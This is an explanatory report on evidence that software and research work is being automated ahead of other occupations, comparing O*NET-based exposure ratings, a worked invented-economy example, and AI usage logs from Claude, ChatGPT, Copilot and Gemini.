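# Evidence that software and research work is being automated ahead of other occupations

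## What it means for one occupation to be automated before another

Since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, economists and AI researchers have tried to work out which jobs the new AI systems will change first. A common answer is software development, with some kinds of research close behind. On this view, AI is taking over the work of people who write software, and parts of the work of researchers, sooner than it is taking over most other work. Crane and Soto, two economists at the US Federal Reserve Board, studied programmers in *AI and Coder Employment* (2026) because they expect any large effect of AI on the job market to appear among programmers first. The claim matters to programmers and also to people in other jobs, who would like to know whether what happens to programmers will later happen to them.

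The order also matters to people who forecast AI takeoff, meaning how fast AI progress could accelerate as systems approach and pass human ability. AI that does some AI research helps to build better AI, which can then do more of the research. Modellers therefore distinguish the share of AI research tasks that AI can do from its share of tasks in the whole economy. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, defines AI capability by the research share, while *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, links computing power to the fraction of all labour tasks that AI can automate. Davidson (2023), in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, tracks both shares and expects the research share to rise first, because code is plentiful as training data, AI research involves little handling of physical objects, and researchers know their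 own work best and face few barriers to automating it. On that view, by the time AI could readily do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks, it would already be doing more than 20% of AI research, and AI progress would be speeding up while most workplaces had changed little. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe an extreme case in which AI keeps getting better at improving AI algorithms without a matching gain at other work, so AI research accelerates but economic output does not. If ordinary office work were automated first, the public would feel the disruption before AI progress began to accelerate.

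### Tasks, occupations and exposure

A task is one activity within a job, such as debugging a program or filing an invoice. An occupation is a bundle of tasks. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, trace this way of thinking to a 2003 paper by the economists Autor, Levy and Murnane, who asked which tasks a technology could do in the worker's place and which it would help the worker do. Coding is a task and software developer is an occupation, and much confusion comes from treating the two as the same.

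Most studies take their bundles of tasks from O*NET, a database of occupations sponsored by the US Department of Labor. In release 30.2, its *Task Statements* file had 18,796 entries, each linking one task to one occupation. A task counts as core if it scores at least 67% on relevance and at least 3.0 on average importance, and as supplemental otherwise. Workers in the occupations and occupational experts rate the tasks, and O*NET updates the ratings in batches. The database has task ratings for 912 occupations, and release 31.0, in August 2026, added new ratings for 205 of them, according to its *What's New?* page (2026). Some task lists may therefore be older than the tools that workers now use.

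These task lists can greatly affect how an occupation is rated. For software developers, O*NET lists tasks such as analysing what users need, directing software testing, and conferring with engineers about what a system can do. Crane and Soto note that the list makes developers look as if they code only a little, but they judged this to be wrong and counted developers as coders anyway. A rater who works strictly from the list scores a job full of meetings and specifications, and may well place it differently from a rater who pictures someone writing code all day.

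Exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or substantially speed up, whether or not anyone uses it that way. In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) counted a task as exposed if a language model, or software built on one, could cut the time a person needs for it by at least half with no loss of quality. They call the 50% threshold somewhat arbitrary and say they chose it because raters could interpret it easily. If AI could exactly halve the time each task takes, an occupation would be fully exposed but still need half its hours from people. Observed exposure is a narrower measure that counts an exposed task only if usage records show automated, work-related use of AI for it.

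Both measures rely on dividing jobs into listed tasks. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that jobs may not divide cleanly this way, because competent work draws on skills nobody writes down and some tasks depend on others. They say their exposure analysis would be largely invalid if the task lists misrepresent how people in an occupation work.

Automation means AI completing a task with little human input, while augmentation means AI helping a person who stays involved. A programmer who gives AI a bug report and gets back a working repair has automated the repair, while one who discusses the bug with a chatbot and then fixes it is using AI as augmentation. Much of the automation in software uses agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, for example, can read code, change it and run the tests. The distinction between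 automation and augmentation does not measure how many hours of human work AI saves. Help that shortens an eight-hour job to four hours saves as much labour as an agent that does half of such jobs entirely, and the exposure scores of Eloundou and colleagues do not distinguish between the two.

### Four orderings

The claim that AI is automating one occupation "before" another can mean that AI is able to do that occupation's work first, is used for it first, takes over a larger share of it, or affects employment in it first.

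An ordering by capability ranks occupations by how much of their work AI could do, but "could" can mean different things. Davidson says AI can readily perform a task if switching to AI would be profitable and take less than a year of engineering and workflow changes. Tests of AI models usually show only whether the model gets the right answer. Cunningham and colleagues call research automatable once AI can match human researchers' improvements at equal cost, though they add that people might still do the research because of slow adoption or regulation.

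Use means what people actually turn to AI for. Yin and Ogut distinguish whether a worker has taken up AI at all from how much the worker uses it after that. A few very heavy users in one occupation can produce as many conversations as many occasional users in another.

The share of work taken over measures how much AI has reduced the hours people need to produce an occupation's output. This is probably the closest of the four to what most people mean by automation. How much people use AI is a poor proxy for it, since someone can spend an afternoon with a chatbot and save no time. Savings on single tasks don't simply add up either, because, as Davidson points out, the tasks in a job connect in messy ways and employers have arranged them around one person who knows the full context. Restructuring a business so that a machine can take over part of a job has typically taken decades. The hours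 removed can be expressed as a share of the occupation's own work or as a share of all the labour that AI replaces.

An ordering by employment ranks occupations by the jobs they lose or gain, which depends partly on demand for what they produce. A coding assistant lets each coder finish sooner. Crane and Soto explain that if customers want only so much software, fewer coders can supply it, but if cheaper software attracts many new buyers, coder employment can grow. They think growth is more likely in the long run than in the short run, because businesses need time to adapt and develop new products.

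Under any of these orderings, the occupation that starts being automated first can differ from the one that finishes first. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* disputes the idea that AI will automate science first and everything else afterwards, but its argument is about when automation finishes. A medical scientist prepares tissue samples, operates laboratory equipment and coordinates long projects with other people. AI that could do all of this could also do most ordinary jobs, so Epoch AI expects a large part of ordinary work to be automated before research is fully automated. The first fifth of research tasks could still be automated early. The argument also covers research and development in general, whereas Davidson's expectation is about AI research, which doesn't involve physical tasks such as preparing tissue samples.

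### An invented economy

The numbers in this example are made up. An economy has 100 workers, including 4 software developers and 12 clerks, and nobody else uses AI. AI replaces 40% of the developers' hours and 20% of the clerks' hours. It could have replaced 60% of the developers' hours and 70% of the clerks' if employers had set it up to. Each hour that AI replaces in software produces ten times as many logged conversations as an hour it replaces in clerical work, perhaps because developers go back and forth with the tool while the clerks' system processes forms in bulk. Afterwards, demand for software rises by 80% and demand for clerical work stays flat.

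| Measure | Developers | Clerks | Further along |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours AI could take over | 60% | 70% | Clerks |
| Share of logged conversations | 87% | 13% | Developers |
| Share of own hours taken over | 40% | 20% | Developers |
| Labour replaced, in workers' worth | 1.6 | 2.4 | Clerks |
| Employment after demand changes | 4.3, up from 4 | 9.6, down from 12 | Clerks |

In this example, AI replaces 40% of the work of 4 developers, or 1.6 workers' worth of labour, and 20% of the work of 12 clerks, or 2.4 workers' worth. Developers have a larger share of their work automated, but AI replaces more clerical labour in total because there are three times as many clerks. Software labour has ten times the weight of clerical labour in the log, so it makes up 16 of the 18.4 units recorded there, or 87%. Someone who saw only the log would conclude that AI is mainly a programming tool, even though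 60% of the labour it replaces is clerical.

A natural correction is to divide an occupation's share of conversations by its share of employment, which gives its representation ratio. For developers this is 87% over 4%, or about 22, and for clerks it is 13% over 12%, or about 1.1. The developers' ratio is about twenty times the clerks', but AI has taken over only twice as large a share of their work. The remaining factor of ten comes from developers having more conversations per hour of work replaced, which dividing by employment does not correct for.

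Employment depends on sales. With demand up 80%, customers want as much software as 7.2 developers would once have produced. AI does 40% of that work and people do the other 60%, which takes 4.3 developers. Demand for clerical work has not changed, so 9.6 clerks are enough. Developer jobs have therefore increased while clerical jobs have fallen by a fifth, even though AI does a larger share of the developers' work. If demand for software had risen by only 50%, the economy would have needed 3.6 developers, with AI just as good at coding.

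The rise in demand also complicates the count of labour. AI now does the work of 2.9 workers in software and 2.4 in clerical work. But customers would not have ordered much of that software at the old price, and developers as a group work more hours than they did before AI arrived. Software is therefore ahead at this point if we measure what AI produces, but clerical work is far ahead if we measure the hours people no longer work.

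### Which evidence bears on which ordering

Ratings of occupations estimate what AI can do, based on someone's judgment of a written list of tasks. Tests of AI models measure this directly, but only for tasks that a researcher can set up as a test and score. Even when work ranks high on both measures, an employer may not be using AI for it.

The main evidence on use comes from the AI companies' own records. Each company's records cover people who chose its product, and a large share of coding conversations in them could arise in the same way as the 87% in the invented economy. Yin and Ogut add that such records are informative about how AI helps active users, but much less so about people who do not use the product or whose work AI has displaced. Surveys of workers include nonusers and can rank occupations by how many people have adopted AI, but their samples are often too small for detailed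 occupations.

Employment statistics can help order occupations by employment, but by themselves they cannot separate the effects of AI from those of a slump in the industries that employ an occupation's workers. They also don't measure how much of the work AI has taken over, since the developers in the example gained jobs while AI took on 40% of their work.

The share of work taken over has the least direct evidence. Experiments that time people with and without AI measure hours saved, but only on a few tasks and for the people who took part. To convert those hours into a share of an occupation's work, a researcher also has to know how much of the working week those tasks fill. Records from inside AI companies are more direct, but they cover only a handful of employers, which build the tools and have strong reasons to use them. Yin and Ogut know of no representative source for the whole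 workforce that links the time workers spend on tasks with AI to the task categories in O*NET. Any ranking of all occupations by the share of their work that AI has taken over is therefore, for now, an estimate based on indirect evidence.

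## Ratings of which occupations AI could affect

Exposure scores, the most common form of indirect evidence, combine the judgments of people or AI models about each of an occupation's tasks. Eloundou and colleagues published the best-known set in 2023. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) note that economists still use it in employment studies and that Anthropic uses it to decide which tasks can count towards observed exposure. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses similar ratings, among other measures, for its own AI exposure categories. A mistake in the 2023 ratings can therefore recur in research that seems independent of them.

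### How a task gets its label

Eloundou and colleagues asked raters to imagine a worker of average skill who could use OpenAI's most powerful language model. The model could take in about 2,000 words of text, and it knew nothing from the past year unless the worker supplied it. Raters then chose a label for each task:

- **E0, no exposure:** the model would not halve the time the task takes, or the quality would drop.
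- **E1, direct exposure:** the worker could halve the time with a chatbot alone.
- **E2, exposure with added software:** a chatbot alone would not be enough, but someone could build software on top of the model that would halve the time, such as a tool that searches a company's own documents.

Raters labeled tasks that depended on images separately, and the researchers later counted those tasks as E2. Work was considered equal in quality if the person receiving it would not notice or care that AI had helped.

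In the instructions' worked examples, repairing faulty equipment was E0 because more than half the task is manual. Negotiating a contract was E2 because a model could work from each side's written position, but many people would first have to adopt new tools. The example for computer and information research scientists, applying theory and innovation to create new technology, was E1 because a model can learn the theory in training. This task is close to the creative core of computer science research, and a 2023 chatbot is unlikely to have halved the time it took. Since the label came from the instructions, it is evidence of what the researchers expected of AI rather than of how AI performed.

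The human raters were the researchers themselves and contractors who had experience reviewing the output of OpenAI's models. They knew what language models could do but, as Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge, they did not come from a wide range of occupations. They mostly rated general work activities, which O*NET links to specific tasks, and usually did not see which occupation an activity belonged to. This can matter a lot, because a casino cashier and an online merchant both carry out sales transactions, but only the merchant can do it entirely from a computer. GPT-4 separately labelled all 19,265 tasks then in the database, and was given the occupation for each.

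Human raters and GPT-4 agreed on whether a task was E1 for 81% of tasks, only a little more than the roughly 75% expected by chance. Chance agreement is this high because each gave the E1 label to only about 15% of tasks. The human raters and GPT-4 did much better on the broader question of whether AI could halve the time a task takes, with or without added software. Their average scores for whole occupations also agreed closely, probably because some errors on single tasks cancel out.

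### From task labels to an occupation's score

An E0 task counts as 0 and an E1 task as 1. Eloundou and colleagues calculated scores with no credit, half credit and full credit for E2 tasks, and used half credit for most of their results. If 30% of an occupation's tasks are E1 and 40% are E2, its score is 30% with no credit, 50% with half credit and 70% with full credit.

An occupation's score also depends on how its tasks are weighted. In many of their calculations, Eloundou and colleagues gave core tasks twice the weight of supplemental ones. In an occupation with ten core and five supplemental tasks, each core task then counts for 8% of the score and each supplemental task for 4%, regardless of how many hours workers spend on them. Mouchel and colleagues instead estimated each task's share of working time from O*NET surveys of how often workers do it.

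Two of O*NET's tasks for lawyers show how much these choices matter. GPT-4 labelled both E2 in 2023. Mouchel and colleagues had seven newer models relabel them, using definitions updated for the AI of 2026.

| | GPT-4 labels, 2023 | Seven models, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Presenting cases to judges and juries | E2 | E0 |
| Preparing legal briefs and filing appeals | E2 | E1 |
| Average with no credit for E2 | 0% | 50% |
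| Average with half credit for E2 | 50% | 50% |
| Average with full credit for E2 | 100% | 50% |

With half credit, the average is 50% in both years, even though both labels changed. The 2023 labels mean that AI might speed up both the lawyer's writing and court appearances once someone builds the software, while the 2026 labels mean that it can speed up the writing now but not the court appearances. If the lawyer spends three hours on briefs for every hour in court, weighting by time raises the 2026 score to 75% and leaves the 2023 score at 50%.

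One task for software developers is modifying existing software to correct errors, adapt it to new hardware or improve its performance. One of the seven models broke this down into diagnosing the problem, changing the code and testing the result. According to its output, complex errors and new hardware might still need human expertise or closer integration with other systems, but it labelled the whole task E1 because writing code took up most of the time. Mouchel and colleagues had instructed the models to label a task by whatever takes up most of the worker's time, so that a task would not look exposed just because AI can speed up a small part of it.

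### Where software and research rank

Eloundou and colleagues list the five occupations with the highest scores from each kind of rater. The scores below give half credit for E2 and weight all tasks equally.

| Rank | Human raters | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Survey researchers, 84.4% | Mathematicians, 100% |
| 2 | Writers and authors, 82.5% | Blockchain engineers, 97.1% |
| 3 | Interpreters and translators, 82.4% | Court reporters and captioners, 96.4% |
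| 4 | Public relations specialists, 80.6% | Proofreaders, 95.5% |
| 5 | Animal scientists, 77.8% | Correspondence clerks, 95.2% |

The two lists have no occupation in common. Blockchain engineers are the only software occupation on either, so computer programmers and software developers score at most 77.8% with the human raters and 95.2% with GPT-4. The average occupation scores about 30% with the human raters and 34% with GPT-4.

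Software as a whole does rank high. Eloundou and colleagues compared the human scores with O*NET's ratings of how important various skills are in each occupation. With ten other skills held constant, the score is about 62 percentage points higher at the highest programming rating than at the lowest. For writing, the difference is 47 points. They included programming because they already knew the models could code, but left out the other skills in the same O*NET category, some of which might also have been strongly linked to the scores.

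In *The AI jobs transition framework*, an OpenAI report, Richmond (2026) weights the 2023 ratings by working time and employment and groups occupations into 22 fields. The chart, which appears to run from most to least exposed, lists business and financial work first and computer and mathematical work second, followed by management and office work. Richmond adds that only two of the developer tasks in O*NET, training users and meeting with management, are less exposed in theory, and that AI can now do even these in some formats.

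A more recent set of ratings gives software developers the same score as some much less technical jobs. *Which jobs are at risk from AI?*, from the Indian think tank CSEP, reviews a dashboard by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that gives developers a 9, the same as general office clerks, customer service representatives and market research analysts. Accountants get 8 and medical transcriptionists 10. These scores alone give no reason to expect AI to reach developers before clerks.

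The results for research are more mixed. Mathematicians and survey researchers, who work mainly with symbols and text, are at the top of the two lists. In the comparison with skills, however, the most use of scientific methods is associated with a score 23 points lower than the least use, and critical thinking is also associated with lower scores. Life, physical and social science ranks eighth among the 22 fields in Richmond's chart. This fits the idea that AI could speed up desk research more than laboratory work, although the field includes both.

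Animal scientists, who study livestock, don't fit the pattern. They rank fifth in the human ratings, ahead of every ordinary software job. Raters who judged general activities without seeing the occupation may have missed how much of the work involves animals. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge a similar oddity with barbers, whose fairly high exposure they attribute to not weighting tasks by importance.

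The scores for mathematicians also depend heavily on the rater. GPT-4 and the human raters agreed that all of a mathematician's tasks were exposed, but differed on how much a chatbot could do in 2023 without added software. GPT-4 labelled every task E1, meaning that a chatbot alone could halve the time it takes. The human raters can have labelled at most 56% of the tasks E1, because a higher share would have put mathematicians in their top five occupations, where they do not appear. Most of these raters must therefore have counted on added software for many of the tasks.

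### Older rankings and physical work

Before language models, the best-known ranking of this kind was Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment*, which first circulated in 2013. According to Eloundou and colleagues, experts labelled the occupations they felt confident about, and a statistical model estimated the chance of automation for the rest. The results ranged from almost 0% to 99%, with a median of 59%. They are of little use for identifying which jobs language models could speed up. When Eloundou and colleagues controlled for several other measures, occupations with a higher chance of automation in Frey and Osborne's ranking had slightly lower exposure to language models. With the same controls, the human raters' exposure score was about 4 points lower for an occupation with a 100% chance of automation than for one with a 0% chance.

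The contrast with robots is much stronger. The economist Michael Webb ranked occupations by how closely their tasks resemble the text of robot patents. In the same comparison, exposure to language models is about 37 points lower at the top of that ranking than at the bottom. Eloundou and colleagues found no exposed tasks at all in 34 occupations, including dishwashers, stonemasons and motorcycle mechanics. A job can score very low because the raters did not consider robots, so the language model ratings cannot show whether software work will be automated before work that robots might do.

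Yu (2026), in *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?*, examines this divide across 754 occupations, using the published exposure scores unchanged. Jobs with more hazards, unpleasant surroundings, repetition and outside control tend to have lower AI exposure. The link becomes much weaker after Yu adjusts for physical demands, required preparation and wages, and for language-model exposure it is small enough that it could be zero. These results suggest that exposure scores largely separate desk jobs that require more preparation from physical jobs. Software developers and office clerks both do desk work, so the scores are better at showing that AI could affect both than at showing which it will affect first.

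### How firm the ranking is

AI models can now label every O*NET task cheaply, but they may just repeat what they picked up in training about which jobs AI can do. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, tested this by changing only the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. When the models had no outside evidence, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 changed more than 20% of the labels. When the researchers supplied news articles, research abstracts and survey data on working conditions, the same increase changed fewer than 1.6%.

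Stable labels can still be wrong, since models that read the same articles may make the same mistake every time. The researchers therefore had five people review 200 cases where the evidence had changed a label. The majority preferred the evidence-based label in 70% of cases and the original in 24%. The raters agreed only moderately, and the check is fairly weak because they all came from the researchers' own team or research group.

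Evidence from news and research lowered the scores for computer and mathematical work and for business, finance and management, though the researchers still count computer and mathematical work among the highly exposed fields. Updating the definitions for 2026 without supplying evidence did not lower scores, and in some fields it raised them. The models' scores without evidence seem to have been higher than the news and research supported.

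*Who Counts as Exposed?*, by the same researchers, tests more of these choices. Their seven models were instructed to assume an AI agent that can browse the web and use ordinary office software. The researchers then combined the models' scores, using weights chosen to bring the result closer to how people use Claude. The new scores are lower than the 2023 benchmark in 20 of 22 fields, including computer and mathematical work. They are higher only in legal work, where the score rises from 49% to 60%, and in business and financial work, from 52% to 55%.

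Some individual occupations moved much further. Paralegals rose from 53% to 86% and market research analysts from 50% to 89%, while court reporters fell from 96% to 21% and general pediatricians from 48% to 5%. Across all 923 occupations, the old and new rankings are still very similar, with a rank correlation of 0.91 (1 would mean an identical order). The broad pattern of exposed desk jobs and unexposed physical jobs is therefore reliable, but the ratings don't reliably show exactly where an occupation near the top ranks.

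Part of the fall for software may come from where the researchers drew the line between E1 and E2. Their instructions list searching an organisation's codebase as an example of work that needs added software, so a model following them could give such a task only half credit. Programmers can now give Claude Code or Codex access to a private codebase without building anything. The seven models are also fairly small, which Mouchel and colleagues say may lead to conservative ratings of what larger models can do. A lower score for software in 2026 is therefore not evidence that AI has become less useful to programmers.

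The amount of credit given to E2 tasks matters even more. In the 2023 labels, 41% of tasks need added software or image abilities, compared with 12% to 24% in the newer models' labels. Most of the newer models label more tasks E1 than GPT-4 did. With half credit for E2, 36.2 million US workers are in occupations that score above 50% under the old labels, compared with 30.1 million under the new ones. With no credit, the figures are 5.5 million under the old labels and 8.6 million under the new ones, and the correlation between the old and new rankings falls to 0.54. Mouchel and colleagues argue that no data can settle how much credit is right, because it depends on whether someone wants to know what AI can speed up today or what it could speed up later.

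One check that did not involve Claude compared the new scores with Microsoft researchers' separate classification of O*NET tasks as physical or not. For a random pair of one physical and one non-physical task, the 2023 labels correctly give the non-physical task the higher score about 82% of the time, counting ties as half. The new scores do so 87% to 92% of the time, depending on the version. Part of this gain comes from finer scores, which produce fewer ties. When Mouchel and colleagues rounded their scores to the same three values as the 2023 labels, three of the four versions still did better than those labels, but the version matched to Claude use did worse.

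All of these studies rely on O*NET's task lists, which can be out of date. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Wang, Wei and Wang, 2026) uses job adverts instead. Language models extracted the tasks from 9.4 million US adverts from January 2021 to June 2025 and judged whether current AI tools could substantially cut the time each task takes. Exposure is highest in finance and insurance, professional services, and information. The last two sectors include most software companies, but also many lawyers, accountants and journalists, so the result supports a high score for software but doesn't show that software scores highest.

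The adverts also show that exposure changes when employers change the jobs they offer. Average exposure rose until early 2022, fell through 2023 and then partly recovered. From the third quarter of 2023, 52% of the decline came from employers advertising fewer of the more exposed jobs, 39% from different tasks within similar jobs, and the rest from the two combined. Wang and colleagues see this as companies reorganising work around AI. But the rise ended months before ChatGPT came out, so at least some of the movement has other causes. A score given to programmers in 2023 may describe a somewhat different job from the one employers advertise now.

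### What a high score leaves out

Exposure scores measure the time saved on a task but not the cost of saving it. A task can be rated E2 even if the software it needs would cost more to build than the workers' time is worth. Building the software is probably more worthwhile for jobs in which many workers do the same thing, since a company can spread the cost over all of them, but the scores don't include this.

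The ratings also leave out how often AI makes mistakes and how long a person needs to find them, because raters have to imagine AI producing work of equal quality. Eloundou and colleagues give the example of lawyers, for whom a model's usefulness depends on whether they can trust its answers without checking the original documents. AI saves no time on an exposed task if checking its work takes as long as doing the task. Programmers can catch some mistakes by running automated tests, so their exposed tasks may be easier to hand over to AI than lawyers' tasks with the same scores.

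The scores don't distinguish between AI helping workers and replacing them, so a job with a high score may still need a person. Court reporters are near the top of GPT-4's list, but Richmond points out that most jurisdictions legally require a person to certify each record. Richmond therefore also considers whether a job needs a person for legal, personal or physical reasons, and whether people would buy much more of the work if it became cheaper. On this basis, 18% of US jobs are at relatively high risk of automation in the short term. Another 24% will still need people but perhaps fewer of them, 12% could grow, and 46% are likely to change less.

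Software developers are among the occupations where Richmond expects lower prices to raise demand most. Richmond bases this on guesses by the language model GPT-5.4 about how much more of each occupation's output people would want if the price fell by 10%, and describes those guesses as rough indicators.

A high score also doesn't show when AI might affect an occupation. Eloundou and colleagues say they do not predict when companies will develop or adopt the tools they have in mind. In a later version of the study, they estimate that about 1.8% of jobs could have more than half their tasks affected by language models with simple interfaces. The figure rises to just over 46% when they include current and likely future software. Most of the highly exposed jobs therefore depend on tools that someone still had to build or spread, and the ratings don't show which occupations would get them first.

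In *Mirror Mirror on the Wall*, Benítez-Rueda and Parrado (2024) estimate that, if their average exposure rate applies worldwide, about 980 million jobs would be exposed to AI within one year, 1.33 billion within five and 1.54 billion within ten. The one-year horizon has already passed. They caution that exposure does not translate directly into lost jobs, so these dates are only estimates of when AI could affect the work.

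## Records of what people use AI for

AI companies log what people ask their products to do, and since early 2025 several have published statistics from those logs. The logs can help show whether people use AI for a given task at all, which exposure scores do not measure.

Coding appears to be the main use of AI in records from the chatbot site Claude.ai, but a minor use in records from ChatGPT. *Learning curves*, a report by Anthropic (2026), which makes Claude, found that 35% of Claude.ai conversations in February 2026 involved tasks from computer and mathematical occupations, which account for about 4% of US employment. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, which summarises a 2025 study by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, reports that only 4.2% of ChatGPT messages concerned computer programming.

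### How a conversation becomes an occupational statistic

The 35% comes from the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. For each report, Anthropic samples conversations and has Claude answer a fixed list of questions about them, so that it can publish totals without revealing what anyone wrote. One question is which O*NET task the conversation most resembles. Anthropic adds up the matches by occupation to get each occupation's share of conversations.

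Matching a conversation to an O*NET task identifies the kind of task but not the user's job. If a biology student asks Claude to repair a script that draws graphs, the conversation may match the developer task of correcting errors in software and so count as computer and mathematical work. In February 2026, 42% of conversations on Claude.ai were personal and another 12% were coursework, but Anthropic matches these to O*NET tasks too. It found that questions about sports results and the weather had lowered the average wage attached to the tasks people brought to Claude.

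What people use AI for can differ widely from the usual tasks of their jobs. In a survey of Claude users in Anthropic's June 2026 report, 23% of respondents worked in management, but only 4% of sessions matched management tasks. Anthropic suggests that managers use Claude for things other than managing, though managers may also have been more willing to fill in the survey. When a manager has Claude write a small program, the session counts toward software's share of usage.

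*Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, covers about 100,000 US conversations with Bing Copilot, a free chatbot, from January to September 2024. It classifies them using O*NET's 332 "intermediate work activities", such as editing documents, which are broader than tasks and common to many occupations. For each conversation, a language model listed every activity the user wanted to do and, separately, every activity the AI did. If the AI explained a fault to someone trying to fix a computer, for example, the user's activity was resolving a computer problem and the AI's was explaining technical details. In 40% of conversations, the two lists had no activities in common.

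The matching is far from exact. Tomlinson and colleagues compared the model's labels with those of people on 195 conversations, using a score where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was about 0.51 between two people and about 0.40 between people and the model. The researchers attribute the disagreement to unclear boundaries between activities, which often leave no single right label. Confusing two similar activities probably matters little for a category as broad as software, but it makes exact rankings of individual occupations less reliable.

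### Coding on Claude, from 2025 to June 2026

*Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025), the first paper in Anthropic's series, covered more than four million Claude.ai conversations and found that software development and writing together made up nearly half of all use. Anthropic's *Economic primitives* (2026), which covered November 2025, found that people were using Claude.ai for more than 3,000 different work tasks, but use was still heavily concentrated. The ten most common tasks accounted for 24% of conversations, and Anthropic described the tasks on which use was concentrated as mostly related to coding.

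Three months later the top ten had fallen to 19%. The share of computer and mathematical tasks on Claude.ai had also fallen, by 18% since August 2025, to the 35% given above. Over the same months the share of these tasks in API traffic rose by 14%, and they now make up nearly half of that traffic. Anthropic attributes this shift to coding moving from the chatbot to Claude Code, whose requests reach the model through the API.

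The move from Claude.ai to Claude Code also changes how coding is counted. A conversation on Claude.ai is one record, however long it lasts, but Claude Code breaks work into many smaller API calls, which Anthropic labels as separate tasks. A programmer who once had one long conversation about a bug may now generate one record for reading the code, another for changing it and several more for running the tests. This splitting may therefore explain some of the growth in coding's share of API records.

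New users also affect the chatbot series. Personal conversations rose from 35% to 42% of Claude.ai use between November and February, partly because more casual users signed up. If 40 of every 100 conversations are about code and new users add 25 about recipes and sport, coding's share falls to 32% even though programmers use the chatbot as much as before.

The June 2026 report introduced another measure, for which Anthropic classified conversations by their main output. Code and technical work made up about a sixth of outputs, while written documents and conversational outputs, such as explanations and advice, each made up about a third. These figures cover chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, but leave out Claude Code, so the low share for code does not by itself show that coding use fell.

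The earlier 35% is a share of tasks, while the sixth is a share of outputs. If a programmer asks why a program crashes and gets a written explanation, the task counts as software work but the output counts as an explanation. The June report also puts computer and mathematical tasks at roughly 30% of Claude use, so most of the apparent fall from 35% to a sixth seems to come from counting outputs instead of tasks.

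The logs clearly show that people delegate more when they use an agent. Anthropic rated Claude's autonomy on a scale from 1 to 5, and Claude Code sessions averaged 0.37 points higher than those in chat and Cowork. About two thirds of the gap came from people delegating more on the same kinds of task. A typical conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat and Cowork, while a typical Claude Code session took a single human prompt. Claude Code sessions use Anthropic's most capable models more often, but a gap of 0.26 points remained when Anthropic compared only sessions on its mid-range model, Sonnet. Coding may therefore look more automated than other work partly because programmers were the first to get a product built for delegation.

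### ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini

Claude has a reputation as a tool for programmers, so records of its use are a poor basis for claims about AI use in general. ChatGPT has a much broader range of users. Requests for practical guidance, information or help with writing made up 77% of its messages in June 2025. Among work-related messages, 40% were about writing.

This had changed little a year later. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) still lists practical guidance, writing and information-seeking as the leading uses, and says the fastest-growing one is making and analysing media such as images. Its statistics come from OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which covers accounts that individuals manage themselves but excludes company accounts and the coding agent Codex. As with Claude.ai, a programmer who switches from the chatbot to the coding agent is no longer counted. OpenAI warns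 that, because of these exclusions, the data probably underrepresents business and technical use.

Programming accounts for 4.2% of ChatGPT's 2.5 billion daily messages, or about 105 million messages a day. The percentage is low because people use ChatGPT for many other things, and programmers could still be using it heavily.

Microsoft's records from inside companies are probably more informative about work. *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, an assistant that can draw on a company's own files and emails. It estimates that 82% to 89% of the assistant's use is for work, compared with 27% for ChatGPT. In a sample of about 175,000 prompts from one week in February 2026, almost 60% were requests for information or requests to improve existing text. Under OpenAI's topic categories, 14% of the prompts were for technical help, compared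 with 10% of work-related ChatGPT use. Technical help covers more than programming, including tasks such as analysing data in Excel.

Counts and colleagues also grouped users by job title, which Anthropic's task matching cannot do. The table shows the share of each group's prompts that went to each of three kinds of request.

| Group | Programming | Seeking information | Improving text |
|---|---|---|---|
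| Software development and IT | 20% | 37% | 17% |
| Research and data analysis | 16% | 34% | 21% |
| Engineering and architecture | 10% | 39% | 19% |
| Science and research | 7% | 39% | 26% |
| Marketing and advertising | 2% | 26% | 35% |
| Legal and compliance | 1% | 35% | 32% |

Even among software and IT staff, only a fifth of prompts to Copilot Chat were about programming. These workers probably did much of their AI-assisted coding in tools built into their code editors. Programming's share of Copilot Chat use fell between June and September 2025. Counts and colleagues suggest that the editor tools may explain the drop, but they have not confirmed it. Scientists, like lawyers, used Copilot Chat mainly to find information and polish text.

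Google's first study of this kind, by Iscenko, Strand and colleagues (2026), matched 15 million interactions with its AI products to more than 800 occupations and 4,000 tasks. Google's *Understanding the AI economy* describes use at work as "broad but shallow", which is closer to Copilot's wide spread of office tasks than to Claude's concentration on code.

### A score that ignores how often people code

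Tomlinson and colleagues wanted a score for each occupation that depended less on who uses a product. They drop any activity that makes up less than 0.05% of use. For each of the rest, they multiply the share of conversations in which the AI completed the user's task by the share in which it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity. They then weight each result by the activity's importance in the occupation and add up the results. Suppose the AI completes the task in 80% of conversations about an activity and can handle a moderate part of the activity in 50%. If the activity carries a tenth of the weight in an occupation, it adds 0.04 to that occupation's score. The final score, called AI applicability, averages a score for what users wanted and one for what the AI did.

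Once an activity passes the threshold, a million more coding conversations would change programmers' scores only if they altered the success rates. The score is therefore closer to an exposure rating based on real conversations than to a measure of how much people in an occupation use AI. Its employment-weighted correlation across occupations with the 2023 ratings by Eloundou and colleagues is 0.73. Tomlinson and colleagues think those ratings underestimated how relevant AI is to software developers.

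| Group of occupations | AI applicability, Bing Copilot, 2024 |
|---|---|
| Media and communication workers | 0.38 |
| Sales representatives, services | 0.35 |
| Information and record clerks | 0.33 |
| Mathematical science occupations | 0.32 |
| Computer occupations | 0.29 |
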